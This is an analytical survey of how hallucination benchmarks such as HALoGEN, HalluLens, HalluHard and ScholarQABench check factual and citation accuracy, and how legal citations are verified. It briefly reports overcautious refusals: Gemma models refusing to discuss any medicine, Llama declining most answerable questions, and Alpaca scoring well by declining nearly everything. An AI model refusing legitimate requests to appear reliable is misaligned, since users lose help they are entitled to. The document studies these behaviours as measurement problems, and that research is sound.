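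GAMUT needs far more preparation than a precision score does. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted the rubrics from web sources and then searched again for what it had missed. Chen and colleagues found that ordinary annotators could not improve on these drafts, so a small in-house team revised them in two rounds. The finished rubrics cite more than 9,400 web pages.

That work still doesn't replace a check of precision. Under GAMUT's rules, naming a dish that isn't on the list doesn't change the score. An answer with five real dishes and three invented ones would therefore score the same as one with only the five real dishes, unless an invented dish contradicted another check.

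## Tasks built so that a program can check them

In the benchmarks described so far, designers started with a kind of writing and looked for a way to check it. Some designers instead choose or alter the task until a simple check is enough. For example, if a prompt asks for computer code, a program can look up every software package that the code imports. *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) contains 10,923 prompts across nine tasks, each with its own verifier.

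### The nine tasks in HALoGEN

| Task | Prompts | Form of the answer | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve a programming problem | 1,085 | Code | Look up each imported package in the Python Package Index |
| Find references for a false claim | 1,780 | List | Look up each title in Semantic Scholar |
| Describe a meeting that could not have happened | 1,500 | Prose | A language model decides whether the answer accepts the meeting |
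| Summarise a news article | 1,278 | Prose | A language model compares each claim with the article |
| Simplify a text | 1,000 | Prose | A language model compares each claim with the text |
| Write a biography | 682 | Prose | FActScore |
| List more items than exist | 1,084 | List | A program tests each item |
| Count items and list them | 1,014 | Number and list | A program compares the items with a stored list |
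| Answer yes or no and justify it | 1,500 | One word and reasons | A program compares the yes or no with the right answer |

Ravichander and colleagues describe HALoGEN as a test of long-form generation, but only four of its nine tasks, which contain 41% of the prompts, ask for continuous prose. They also left out tasks that call for opinions, exaggeration or creativity.

The programming problems come from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. A program reads the import lines in each of the model's answers and looks up the names in the Python Package Index, the main public catalogue of Python software, so the check needs no language model or human reader. Invented package names are a security risk, because an attacker can publish malicious software under a name that models tend to invent.

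The check covers only the import lines, so code that imports a real package and computes the wrong result gets a perfect score. Alpaca 7B, a small model from 2023, imported no missing packages, but Ravichander and colleagues note that it seldom produced useful programs.

Even an exact lookup can be wrong. The package check counted win32com in GPT-4's code as invented, but it is real and comes with a package that the index lists as pywin32. When Ravichander and colleagues traced some of the missing names through training data, they found other packages listed under different names, as well as files from programmers' own projects. They compared only their model-based verifiers with human labels, so nobody knows how often the package check makes this mistake.

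Each prompt in the reference task is a request for papers that support a false claim, such as that chloroquine can cure coronavirus. The best response is to decline. If a model lists papers anyway, a program searches for each title in Semantic Scholar, a large index of academic work. A title that isn't there is probably invented, so the check is good at finding this kind of reference failure. But the program checks only the title, so a real title with the wrong authors, journal or year passes. It also doesn't check for content failures, so a trial that found chloroquine useless would pass as a reference for the claim that it works. Ravichander and colleagues leave that problem to future work, and *HalluHard* is one benchmark that addresses it.

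HALoGEN's overall measure, the utility score, treats the two kinds of task differently. Let h be the share of an answer's claims that fail the check. Then

utility = 1 − h if the model should answer and does, and 0 if it declines

utility = 1 if the model should decline and does, and 0 if it answers

GPT-4 answered 48% of the reference prompts, and 33% of the titles it gave were missing from Semantic Scholar. Its utility score is the share of prompts it declined, 52%, so the score would have been the same if every title had been real.

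For the impossible meetings, Ravichander and colleagues paired 400 well-known people whose lives did not overlap. One prompt asks about a famous meeting between Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, although Watt died 25 years before Nietzsche was born. The dates alone rule out the meeting, so no source has to mention it. The verifier, Llama 2 70B, checks only whether the answer accepts that the meeting took place. An answer that rejects the meeting but gives the wrong year for Watt's death still passes. GPT-4 and three Llama models rejected every meeting, so the task was already too easy for some models.

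### How far to trust HALoGEN's scores

Ravichander and colleagues labelled 100 items by hand for each of three tasks. Their labels agreed with the verifier on 91% of claims in summaries, 92% in simplified texts and 83% of the verdicts on meetings, with margins of error of about 5 to 7 points either way because the samples were small. Surprisingly, agreement was lowest on the meetings, where the judge's decision looks easiest, so a simple question did not guarantee reliable verdicts. GPT-3.5 judged the summaries and simplified texts, but a different model judged the meetings, so the cause could be either the judge or the answers.

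A model's rank on one task only weakly predicted its rank on another. The rankings of the 14 models were similar for summarisation and simplification, and the rankings for biographies correlated positively but imperfectly with those for the other tasks. Alpaca 7B came first on references and joint first on packages, but last on summaries. Ravichander and colleagues conclude that a benchmark needs many domains.

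Some of these differences probably come from the scoring, though. Alpaca came first on references because it declined 97% of the prompts. The yes-or-no questions come in three sets. The right answer is always "yes" in the set that asks whether a number is prime, and always "no" in the other two. A model that tends to give one of those answers can score well without working out any of the answers. RedPajama 3B, one of the weakest models in the study, got 61% of these questions right, while GPT-4 got 14%. The paper's most striking figure, a hallucination rate of up to 86% for GPT-4, comes from that 14%.

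The scores are now mainly of historical interest, since the newest models in the study date from 2024. The tasks are still useful to researchers who need labelled errors. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) traces hallucinations to the parts of a prompt that trigger them. It uses six of the nine tasks because checking answers with a program keeps the labels independent of a language model's judgement. The biography task, one of the six, is an exception because FActScore uses a language model as its verifier.

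### Questions about things that don't exist

The impossible meetings involve real people, whereas in HalluLens, Bang and colleagues ask about things that have never existed. For 8,000 prompts, a program mixes words from the names of real animals, plants, bacteria or medicines, and keeps a new name only if it is missing from a database of real ones. One result is "Penapis lusitanica", supposedly an animal. For another 1,950 prompts, language models make up businesses, events and products, such as a bookstore in Hong Kong called Storyhouse, and each name is kept only if a web search finds nothing under it. Models often recognised names they had made up themselves, so two models propose names and a third combines them.

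If a question asks about something that doesn't exist, any specific description of it is invented, so nobody has to split the answer into claims or find sources for them. A judge model decides only whether the answer treats the thing as real, and it agreed with people 94.8% of the time. The remaining doubt is mostly about whether some of the names might belong to real things. A small shop can exist without appearing in a web search, and the species database has about 145,000 records, far fewer than the number of species biologists have named.

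This design tests only abstention, not writing, because the right response contains no claims about the subject. A model that declined every request would get a perfect score. Google's Gemma models came close to doing this with medicines, because they refused to give information about any medicine, real or invented.

Results on answerable questions help separate good judgement from general caution. Llama 3.1 405B accepted 6.9% of the invented names on average, while GPT-4o accepted 42.3%. But Llama also declined to answer 57% of HalluLens's short questions about real facts, compared with 4% for GPT-4o. Llama may have been better at recognising inventions, but part of its lead must come from its general reluctance to answer.

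The rate also depends on how the designers make the names. GPT-4o accepted 66% of the mixed names but only 19% of those that language models had made up, and all 13 models in the study accepted mixed names more often. A scientific name assembled from real parts probably looks more familiar to a model than the name of an unknown shop does. The 42% average is therefore a poor measure of how often the model invents details about unknown things in general. The tasks are still in use. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) combines all three HalluLens tasks with RAGTruth, in which people marked the hallucinated words in answers based on supplied documents.

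### Long texts from supplied facts

Designers can still ask for long answers if they supply the facts to be included. In *LongWeave*, Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2025) first decide what a program should check, then create the prompt. For their biography task, a program invents a person and a set of relationships. It stores each fact as a plain sentence and as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as "Anna Berg, studied at, University of Oslo" (an invented example). The model under test receives the triples and must include them all in a biography of a given length, up to 8,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A judge model then checks which of the stored sentences the biography covers.

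This makes factual recall easy to measure, because the designers have already decided what a complete answer contains. Scores are also fairly stable across judge models. Six judges gave the same biographies by Llama 3.1 8B scores between 57.9 and 60.7. On LongWeave's news task, where an article also has to follow the Associated Press's style rules, the same judges' scores ranged from 10.4 to 28.9. Xiao and colleagues compared the judges only with one another, so their agreement with human readers is unknown for both tasks.

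In a third task, the model writes a sales report from an invented table of transactions. The program creates questions about the table along with their answers, so the rows that belong in each calculation are known, which may not be true when someone checks a real data analysis. The best of the 23 models scored 35.7%, compared with 89.3% for the best on biographies. But the report answers fixed questions, so if sales fell, the score doesn't depend on whether the writer found a convincing reason.

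When the facts are supplied, the model does not have to know anything about the person or decide what to include. Inventing extra facts also does not lower its coverage rate. Xiao and colleagues say they penalise fabricated information, but the only metric they list for the biography task is the coverage rate.

They also classified 1,233 failures in texts by Qwen3-32B across all seven LongWeave tasks. Fabricated facts made up 27 of them (2.2%), while missing facts made up 156 (12.7%). This is weak evidence that the model rarely invents things, because a model has little need to add facts when the prompt already contains enough material for a full answer. If the prompt says only "Tell me a bio of" someone, the model has to supply the facts itself.

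### Synthetic documents with known contents

*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2026) describes RIKER, a benchmark that uses a large body of documents but does not require long answers. Templates turn a database of invented people, properties and contracts into leases, sales agents' reports and staff evaluations. The collections range from 110 to 637 documents. The same agent can appear in all three kinds of document because the names come from a shared pool, so the questions can require a model to combine documents. One question might be about the rent in a single lease, and another about how many leases a landlord has.

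The database also supplies the answer key, and fixed rules compare each answer with it. No language model writes the documents or grades the answers, so the same answer always gets the same score. Roig can also generate a fresh collection at any time, which can't have been in any model's training data. He tried four models on four collections, and the accuracy of the best ones varied by less than 2%.

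About a tenth of the questions are deliberately about things that aren't in the documents, such as a person who is never mentioned or the pet deposit in a lease that has no pet clause. Unlike the web, RIKER's database contains every fact about the invented world it covers, so a fact missing from the database doesn't exist.

In a larger study, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), Roig tested 35 models with publicly available weights. He gave them about 32,000 tokens of documents and reported each model's results at the setting that produced the fewest invented answers. GLM 4.5 did best, inventing answers to 1.2% of the trap questions, while the median model invented answers to about 25%. With 200,000 tokens of documents, all 11 models that could accept that much text invented answers to more than 10%.

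Finding facts and not inventing them turned out to be separate abilities. Llama 3.1 70B and GLM 4.5 Air both answered about 90% of the questions on single documents correctly, but on the trap questions Llama invented an answer 49.5% of the time and GLM 3.4%. The two would have scored nearly the same on a test with only answerable questions. The study covers only English documents and no commercial models such as GPT or Claude. Roig, who works at Kamiwaza AI, notes that nobody has replicated the findings with a different framework.

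RIKER can grade answers with certainty only if they are short. Some prompts tell the model to reply with only a number so that a program can read the result. Grading a two-page review of the leases against the answer key would first require finding the claims in the prose, which would bring back the errors the design avoids. Roig calls success on RIKER a "necessary (not sufficient)" condition for success with real documents. Real leases can also contain later amendments that contradict the original text, or clauses that two lawyers would read differently, and a single correct entry in a database cannot represent either.

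### Summaries

Each summarisation prompt contains its own reference source, so the task needs no invented world. In HALoGEN's version, GPT-3.5 splits a summary of a news article into claims and decides whether the article supports each one. This avoids errors from web search, and the source cannot be incomplete. A claim that isn't in the article counts as a hallucination even if it is true. The check doesn't detect errors in the article or measure whether the summary includes the important points.

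Most of the models in HALoGEN did well on this task. For eight of the 14, between 2% and 4% of the claims in their summaries were unsupported. In biographies, where they had to rely on memory, the same eight had between 13% (GPT-4) and 51% (Llama 2 7B and 13B). The biography figures are probably somewhat too high, since FActScore rejects true claims that Wikipedia omits, but they vary far too widely to be predicted from the summary figures.

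Bang and colleagues give figures for newer models. The first column below comes from the company Vectara's leaderboard as of December 2024, and the other two come from HalluLens. The last column leaves out questions the model declined to answer.

| Model | Hallucination rate in summaries | Unsupported claims in long answers from memory | Wrong short answers from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 29.0% | 45.2% |
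| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.9% | 43.1% | 26.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.0% | 47.6% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.4% | 54.6% | 48.4% |

The columns use different graders and units, so a ratio between them would mean little. Comparisons within each column are more useful. Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 3.3 70B are nearly tied on summaries but 23 points apart on short questions. The larger model also declined many more of those questions. GPT-4o leads on summaries and long answers but not on short questions.

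A model can summarise an article about a chemist who wasn't in its training data, as long as it reads the text correctly. To write about her from memory, it must have learned the facts, recall them correctly, and detect when it can't. The two tasks therefore produce different errors. Ravichander and colleagues examined 100 unsupported statements in summaries by the stronger models and found that 83 misstated something in the article and 17 brought in outside information. They also found that when Llama models gave wrong answers about which universities US senators had attended, the right answer was often in C4, a large collection of web text that the researchers treated as a likely source of the training data. The models had probably been trained on the fact and still failed to produce it, and a test that includes the fact in the prompt cannot detect that failure.

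## Scientific writing and the checking of citations

Scientific writers give sources for most of their claims, and readers expect language models to do the same when answering scientific questions. Citations make such answers partly checkable. If an answer states that a protein slows tumour growth and cites a paper from 2014, a checker can open that paper and see whether it reports the result, instead of searching the whole literature. But citations help only with the sentences that have them, and a correctly cited paper may still be wrong.

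### Reference failure and content failure

A citation can fail in two ways. In a reference failure, the cited work doesn't exist, or the answer misidentifies it, for instance by naming the wrong journal. In a content failure, the work exists but doesn't support the claim.

*HalluHard* gives an example of a content failure involving SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short questions. A model wrote that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the paper that introduced it. The paper exists and the bibliographic details are right, so a program that looked up the title would find nothing wrong. But the paper contradicts the claim, because SimpleQA was limited to questions whose answers would not change over time.

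Looking up a title takes a moment, while checking content requires the full text and a reader who can follow it. Some studies therefore count only reference failures, as HALoGEN does with its title check. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of invented references in academic writing, tested ten models on the same prompts. The share of invented references ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5 mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5 nano had the second-lowest rate (23.3%) and DeepSeek V3.1 the third-lowest (28.9%). The published test statistics imply about 69,000 citations, so chance can't explain differences this large.

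The models also differed in how many citations they gave. The two GPT-5 models gave 3,555 and 3,293, while each of the others gave between 5,393 and 9,117. A model that cites only the works it can reproduce most accurately will invent fewer references, so selective citing may explain part of GPT-5 mini's low rate. It can't explain all of it, because GPT-5 nano gave about as few citations and twice the share of them were invented.

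### HalluHard's questions and conversations

*HalluHard*, released in February 2026, tests for both kinds of failure. Its 950 opening questions cover four fields, and experts in each field reviewed them.

| Field | Opening questions | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 250 | GPT-5 mini wrote them from the abstracts of papers |
| Medicine | 250 | GPT-5 mini wrote them from published clinical guidelines |
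| Law | 250 | Mostly from an existing set of legal questions, with 50 modelled on past bar exams |
| Coding | 200 | The makers followed an earlier study of invented software packages |

The papers date from 2023 or earlier, so the models could have seen them in training. Half are obscure, with 5 to 30 citations, and half are well known, with more than 1,000. The questions can be general. One is about how survival analysis, a branch of statistics, handles patients whose outcome is unknown when a study ends, which any textbook on the subject explains.

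After the model's first answer, a second language model reads the conversation and writes a follow-up question that a user might ask. It does this twice, so each conversation contains three answers. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources in the text. In the legal version, each sentence that relies on an outside source must end with a citation.

### From a cited claim to a verdict

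In law, medicine and research, a program extracts atomic claims from the answers. Its instructions for law limit it to claims with citations, and exclude works that the answer merely lists and remarks expressing the model's own uncertainty. The makers describe the instructions for the other two fields as similar.

The judge, which uses GPT-5 mini, then searches the web for evidence on each claim. It can run up to five searches, each returning five results, and stops once it has enough evidence. In each round it typically opens up to two web pages and one PDF, splits the text into blocks, and keeps those closest in meaning to the claim, up to about 1,500 words. If it still can't decide, a model with its own web search takes over.

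A scientific paper is often several times longer than 1,500 words. The judge can therefore find the sentence that reports a result and miss a later sentence that limits the result to certain patients.

The judge gives one verdict on the reference and another on the content, and the claim counts as a hallucination if either fails. Under the judge's instructions, every bibliographic detail in the citation must be right, and a source that supports only part of a claim doesn't count as support. Suppose an answer states that a drug cut deaths by a fifth in patients over 60, but the trial found that reduction in patients of all ages. The whole claim fails, although many readers would call it nearly right.

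If a website blocks the judge, the instructions tell it not to record a hallucination. The published rate is

H = hallucinated claims / claims that the judge could verify

so claims with inaccessible sources should drop out. Many journals charge for access, which means that the research results probably lean towards papers that anyone can open.

To save money, the makers used 100 of the 250 opening questions in each of these three fields and randomly sampled up to five claims from each answer. That gives at most 100 × 3 × 5 = 1,500 claims per model and field. For a rate near 30%, the margin of error is a little over 2 percentage points either way, or somewhat more because claims from the same answer tend to be wrong together.

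A model can raise its precision score by making fewer and safer claims, which is a familiar weakness of the metric. The makers also present the sampling as a partial remedy for this, but it does little to help. A random sample has, on average, the same share of errors as the full answer, so a model that writes only safe claims still gets a low hallucination rate. The sampling does stop very long answers from dominating the total.

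Coding answers rarely contain citations, so the judge reads each one whole and looks for three kinds of invention: installation commands for packages that don't exist, imports of missing packages or functions, and calls to functions or options that a real package lacks. HALoGEN's package lookup would miss a call to read_jsonl in pandas, for example, because pandas is a real Python package but has no function with that name. One invention makes the whole answer count as hallucinated, and the judge doesn't check whether the program does what the user wanted.

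### Results in the four fields

The table gives hallucination rates for some of the models in *HalluHard*. The newest models in the study date from December 2025.

| Model | Research | Medicine | Law | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 96.9% | 95.3% | 77.3% | 71.0% | 85.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 88.6% | 88.1% | 55.7% | 74.6% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.1% | 85.9% | 46.0% | 31.7% | 61.9% |
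| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 85.6% | 44.8% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 29.6% | 29.2% | 33.0% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 75.3% | 74.0% | 33.5% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 52.6% | 48.8% | 35.6% | 15.8% | 38.2% |

Without search, every model in the study failed on at least three-quarters of its cited claims in research. Web search cut Opus's failure rate by about two-thirds in research and medicine, but by only about a quarter in law. In coding, Opus's failure rate rose by 3.3 points with search, though with 600 answers this may be due to chance. Search did not improve GPT-5.2-thinking's results in law, but it halved the model's failure rate in coding.

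The averages combine a rate per claim in three fields with a rate per whole answer in coding. Opus with search has nearly the same rate in research (29.6%) and coding (29.0%), but the two results are not equally good. If 29.6% of claims fail independently, an answer with just five claims has an 83% chance of containing at least one failure (1 − 0.704⁵). Failures cluster, so the real figure would be lower, but most research answers would probably still count as hallucinated under the coding rule.

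The comparison with search covers only models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The makers left out Gemini's search because their judge could not open the links it returned, and the open models had no built-in search. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about search in general, and search helped one of the two models tested with it a good deal more than the other.

In law, research and medicine, later answers contained more failures than earlier ones. The makers suggest that models build on their own mistakes, because each model sees the whole conversation before it answers again. But in research, GPT-5.2 repeated only 34 of the 166 wrong references from its first answers, and Opus only 10 of 256, which seems too few to explain most of the increase. The follow-up questions may also be harder, since the model that writes them is told to be specific. In coding, the failure rate fell from one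 answer to the next, and the makers noticed that follow-ups there narrowed the problem to a single function or bug.

More reasoning did not reliably help either. In law, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% without reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at all three levels tested. The makers note that models tend to write longer, more detailed answers when they reason more, which gives them more opportunities for error.

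### Real papers that don't support the claim

For research questions, the makers also report reference failures and content failures separately. Web search cut Opus's reference failures from 38.6% to 7.0% and its content failures from 83.9% to 29.5%. The makers conclude that content failures are far more common than reference failures, but part of that difference arises because, under the judge's rules, a claim with a failed reference also fails on content.

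Subtracting the reference failures from the overall hallucination rate leaves the share of claims citing a correctly identified work that doesn't support them.

| Model | Reference fails | Reference correct, content fails | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
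| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |

Without search, Opus had similar numbers of reference failures and content failures. Search removed most of the reference failures for both models but reduced content failures only for Opus. With search, GPT-5.2-thinking cited a real work that did not support the claim 46.2% of the time, almost the same rate as without search. A reader who checked only whether GPT-5.2-thinking's references exist would conclude that search had nearly solved the problem.

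The makers offer two explanations. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open directly from the search results, so a model may have found a paper and guessed its contents. GPT also retrieved more research papers, while Claude cited more encyclopedic sources. Opus's better result may therefore come partly from choosing pages that it and the judge could read easily. That would be a doubtful advantage in a literature review, whose readers want the original studies.

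Results from two studies also suggest that a low rate of invented references doesn't guarantee that the references support the claims. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Claude Haiku 4.5 invented references five times as often as GPT-5 mini. On the research questions in *HalluHard*, where a claim also fails if its source doesn't support it, the two models had nearly equal failure rates without search, at 92.9% and 92.6%. The prompts, and probably the model settings, differed between the studies.

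A smaller experiment in *HalluHard* used 350 short questions, some about papers that don't exist and others about real papers with fewer than 50 citations. One question was about the DOI, the permanent identifier, of a paper on blood plasma donors that had six citations. Models tended to decline the questions about invented papers but give wrong answers about the obscure real ones. *HalluHard* suggests that obscure papers may leave just enough trace in the training data to prompt a guess. If so, tests with invented items, such as those in HalluLens, will make models look more cautious than they are with the specialised literature that scientists cite.

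### How often the judge agrees with people

The table shows how often each of three automatic judges agreed with the consensus of two postgraduate students, who labelled about 120 claims from ten research answers.

| Comparison | Reference | Content |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| The benchmark's judge with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| An OpenAI model with web search, with the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
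| SAFE with the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |

All three judges did well on references. On content, the benchmark's judge beat SAFE by 6.1 points, or about seven claims out of 120, and the OpenAI model by about four claims. It cost about a third as much as the OpenAI model. The students' agreement with each other isn't a strict upper limit on the judges' scores, because the judges were compared with the consensus rather than with one student. Still, the benchmark's judge seems somewhat less reliable on content than a second student would be.

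Opening full texts explains only part of the judge's lead over SAFE. In one case, an answer cited a 2016 review of leptoquarks, a kind of hypothetical particle, for a claim about how they affect a rare particle decay. SAFE rejected the claim because its snippets described the review only in general terms. The benchmark's judge opened the review, found the passage and accepted the claim. Missing context like this accounted for half the cases in which the judge was right and SAFE was wrong. In the other half, the two differed in how closely they required the source's wording to match the claim.

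Some citations were too vague for even the students to trace reliably. If an answer gave only an author and a year, one student might settle on a likely paper while the other concluded that no matching paper dealt with the topic. Both students still judged the content of such claims unsupported, so their disagreement didn't change whether a claim counted as a hallucination.

If the judge is wrong on 12.1% of claims, any single rate is quite uncertain. Opus's measured rate in research is 29.6%, but its true rate would be 17.5% if every mistake was a wrongly rejected claim, or 41.7% if every one was a wrongly accepted claim. The judge makes mistakes in both directions, so the true rate is probably nearer the middle. The 23-point lead over GPT-5.2-thinking looks fairly safe unless the judge treats the two models' sources very differently. That could happen, since one model cites more encyclopedias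 and the other more research papers, and ten answers are too few to test it.

### Whether a required citation changes the task

OpenAI reports that, without web access, gpt-5-thinking gets about 1.1% of its claims wrong on LongFact's concept prompts. The corresponding rate on *HalluHard*'s research questions, also without web access, is 87.3%. Harder topics and stricter grading can explain some of this difference. But much of it probably comes from the citations, because a model that explains the International Monetary Fund almost without error is unlikely to be wrong about nearly everything in statistics or physics.

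Requiring a model to cite sources produces some of the errors that the benchmark counts, because the model has less freedom than a person to refuse to give a reference. A statistician explaining survival analysis from memory might make no mistakes. If she had to end every sentence with an exact reference and couldn't look anything up, she would get many of the references wrong, and she would probably refuse to give most of them.

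This objection is weaker for models with web search, which can look up the references, and for research and law, where a citation is part of what the reader needs. A scientist who asks for sources and receives invented ones is misled even if the rest of the answer is true. But the rates without search don't measure the share of false statements in ordinary answers to scientific questions.

The requirement also means that the extractor takes only claims with citations, so a model that cites its well-documented claims and leaves its speculation uncited will do better than one that tries to cite everything. In law, Opus yielded 1,184 of a possible 1,500 claims at low effort and 1,454 at high effort, because some answers had fewer than five claims to sample.

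Researchers could easily measure whether requiring citations makes a model's answers more accurate. They could ask the same model the same questions with and without the requirement, remove all citations from the answers, and have specialists judge whether the claims are true. If both sets of answers were equally accurate, the requirement would change only the references. If the answers written with citations were more accurate, asking for sources would be worthwhile even for readers who never open them.

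### True claims with failed citations

A claim can be true even if the cited paper doesn't support it. If an answer correctly states that aspirin reduces the risk of a second heart attack but cites a real trial of aspirin for migraine, that would count as a content failure. Conversely, a citation check would pass a claim that accurately reports a paper's result, even if later research has shown the result to be wrong.

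The SimpleQA example is different because the claim is about the cited work itself, so if the paper contradicts it, the claim is false. The same applies to claims about what a study measured, how many patients it enrolled or what its authors concluded. Checking these claims against the cited work is close to checking whether they are true. For claims about the world, the cited work is only one of many possible sources of evidence.

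Converting a rate of failed citations into a rate of false claims therefore requires further labels. Suppose, for example, that 70% of the claims with failed citations are true, as are all the claims with good citations. Opus would then make false claims 25% of the time without search (0.84 × 0.3) and 9% of the time with search. If only 30% of the claims with failed citations were true, the figures would be 59% and 21%.

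*HalluHard* defines a hallucination as an unsupported claim, whether or not the claim is false, so its hallucination rate can be calculated without these labels. It treats a source that can be found and that supports the claim as evidence that the model drew on that source. A missing or unsupportive source is much weaker evidence that the model had no basis for the claim. A model that states a textbook fact but gives the wrong page range has most likely learned the fact from its training data, so it makes sense to call the reference a hallucination, but not the fact.

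### Benchmarks for literature reviews

A literature review has to find the relevant studies, report them correctly, compare them and explain where they disagree. *OpenScholar* (2024) presents a system that writes such reviews and introduces ScholarQABench to test them. The benchmark has 2,967 literature questions and 208 long answers written by experts in computer science, physics, biomedicine and neuroscience.

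Newer systems still use the benchmark, including *SciRAG* (2025), which searches papers and plans an outline before it writes, and *SciAtlas* (2026), which organises scientific knowledge for AI research systems. The two papers describe how the benchmark's parts work as follows.

| Part | What the system has to do | What graders compare, apart from citations |
|---|---|---|
| SciFact | Decide whether the literature supports or contradicts a claim | The label with a stored label |
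| PubMedQA | Answer a yes-or-no question in biomedicine | The answer with a stored answer |
| QASA | Answer a question that requires reasoning about a machine-learning paper | The wording with a reference answer |
| Computer science | Answer a literature review question | The answer with a rubric that experts wrote |
| Biomedicine and neuroscience | Answer a literature review question | Nothing further |
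| Mixed fields | Answer a literature review question | A model grades organisation, relevance and coverage |

The first three parts are close to short-form questions or have a reference answer. QASA uses ROUGE-L, a word-overlap metric. The other parts require synthesis, and the graders rely heavily on citations to score it.

To calculate the citation score, an attribution model checks sentence by sentence whether passages support the statements in the answer. Citation recall is the share of statements needing a citation that have adequate support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their statement and are necessary. The score is again the harmonic mean of the two. Suppose an answer has ten statements that need citations, eight of them adequately supported, and 12 citations, nine of which meet both conditions for precision. Its recall is 80%, its precision is 75% and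 its score is 77%.

This recall measures whether an answer supports the statements it makes. Unlike the factual recall of earlier benchmarks, it does not measure whether the answer includes the statements that a good review should contain. An answer that summarised five minor papers with perfect citations would score 100% even if it omitted the trial that settled the question.

Most of the benchmark's questions have no other check. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026), a paper on a system that supplies AI agents with life sciences literature, gives 1,451 questions for biomedicine and 1,308 for neuroscience, together 93% of the 2,967 questions. The remaining 208 match the number of expert-written answers, so the biomedicine and neuroscience questions apparently have no expert answers. A team that reports results on thousands of questions may therefore be reporting mainly how well its sentences match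 their citations.

*EMBL AI Librarian* leaves out the single-document parts because it aims to test synthesis of the open literature. It reports citation scores on the biomedicine and neuroscience questions and on 29 questions from the mixed part. These questions suit that purpose, but the score measures the support for individual sentences, not the quality of the synthesis. Errors by AttrScore, the 2023 attribution model it uses, on specialist biomedical text would also affect every system's score.

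The citation score may even penalise synthesis. A sentence about what most trials found depends on a group of papers, but the attribution model checks it only against the passages that the answer cites. A writer would score higher by describing each trial in its own sentence and leaving the comparison to the reader.

Retrieval also changes what a citation score means. A system that writes from passages in a fixed collection of papers is unlikely to invent a reference, because it can cite the passages it is given, so its errors will mostly be in content. A model that writes from memory can make both kinds of error, so two systems can get the same score for quite different mistakes.

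Scores from different papers may not be comparable either. *SciRAG* requires the system to find the evidence for SciFact, PubMedQA and QASA itself, although the original datasets came with the relevant paper or abstract. Systems may also search different collections, in which case a better score could simply mean that a system had access to more papers. *EMBL AI Librarian* avoids this problem in one comparison by using its own search method on the same papers that *OpenScholar* used.

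### Rubrics and long research reports

The expert rubrics in computer science come closest to checking synthesis. A rubric can include a criterion for a central disagreement in the field, so an answer that omits the disagreement loses marks even if all its citations are good. Only someone who knows the field well can write such a criterion, which may be why only one of ScholarQABench's literature review parts has rubrics. Using a model to grade coverage, as in the mixed part, is cheaper, but the model can identify a missing study only if it has information about the study or an expert's answer to compare with.

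A rubric also goes out of date. If experts wrote one in 2024 and a large trial overturned their conclusion in 2026, a review that reported the new result could lose marks. Citation checks don't have this problem, because they test each claim against whatever source the writer chose.

Length makes both methods harder to use. Suppose a research agent, a system that searches and writes with little supervision, produces a report with 200 cited claims. At the pace of the students who checked answers for *HalluHard*, one person would need 8 to 17 hours to check them all. Sampling five claims from each report is enough to estimate an average over hundreds of reports, but it gives little information about any single report. If ten of the 200 claims were unsupported, a sample of five would include at least one only about 23% of the time.

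Checking every citation in a report would still leave its main conclusion untested. A report on a vitamin supplement might accurately cite 30 studies, 20 of which found a benefit, and conclude that the supplement works. If the ten studies that found no benefit were larger and better designed, the conclusion is probably wrong even though every citation is accurate. To catch the mistake, a grader would have to weigh the studies against one another.

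## Legal writing

A legal citation, like a scientific one, can be wrong because the source doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim. It can also be wrong because a later decision overturned the rule, or because the rule comes from a jurisdiction whose law doesn't apply to the question. Of these four errors, a lookup in a database of court decisions reliably catches only the invented case.

### What a lookup can catch

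In 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). American lawyers identify a case by volume, series and page, as in "347 U.S. 483" for *Brown v. Board of Education*. A program can look up that reference and find that no such case exists, or that the reference belongs to a different case. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* lists mismatches between a case and its reference as a separate type of error. A program with the full text of an opinion can also check whether a quotation appears in it.

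Checking that a cited case exists does little to catch an answer that misdescribes it. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) gives examples from commercial legal research tools. In one, Westlaw's tool cited *Robers v. United States* for the rule that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has got back part of the money. The Supreme Court had held the opposite. Because the case and its citation are real, someone has to read the opinion to find the mistake.

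Legal publishers maintain citators, databases that record how later decisions treated each case. A citator can flag an overruled case only if the answer cites it. LexisNexis's tool, Lexis+ AI, presented the rule from *Arturo D.* as current law and cited *People v. Lopez*, the decision that overturned it. *Lopez* is still valid, so looking up its status would not reveal the error. Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing anything. Magesh and colleagues suspect that it adds citations after writing the text and omits cases with a warning flag, which would leave the claims that most need checking without citations.

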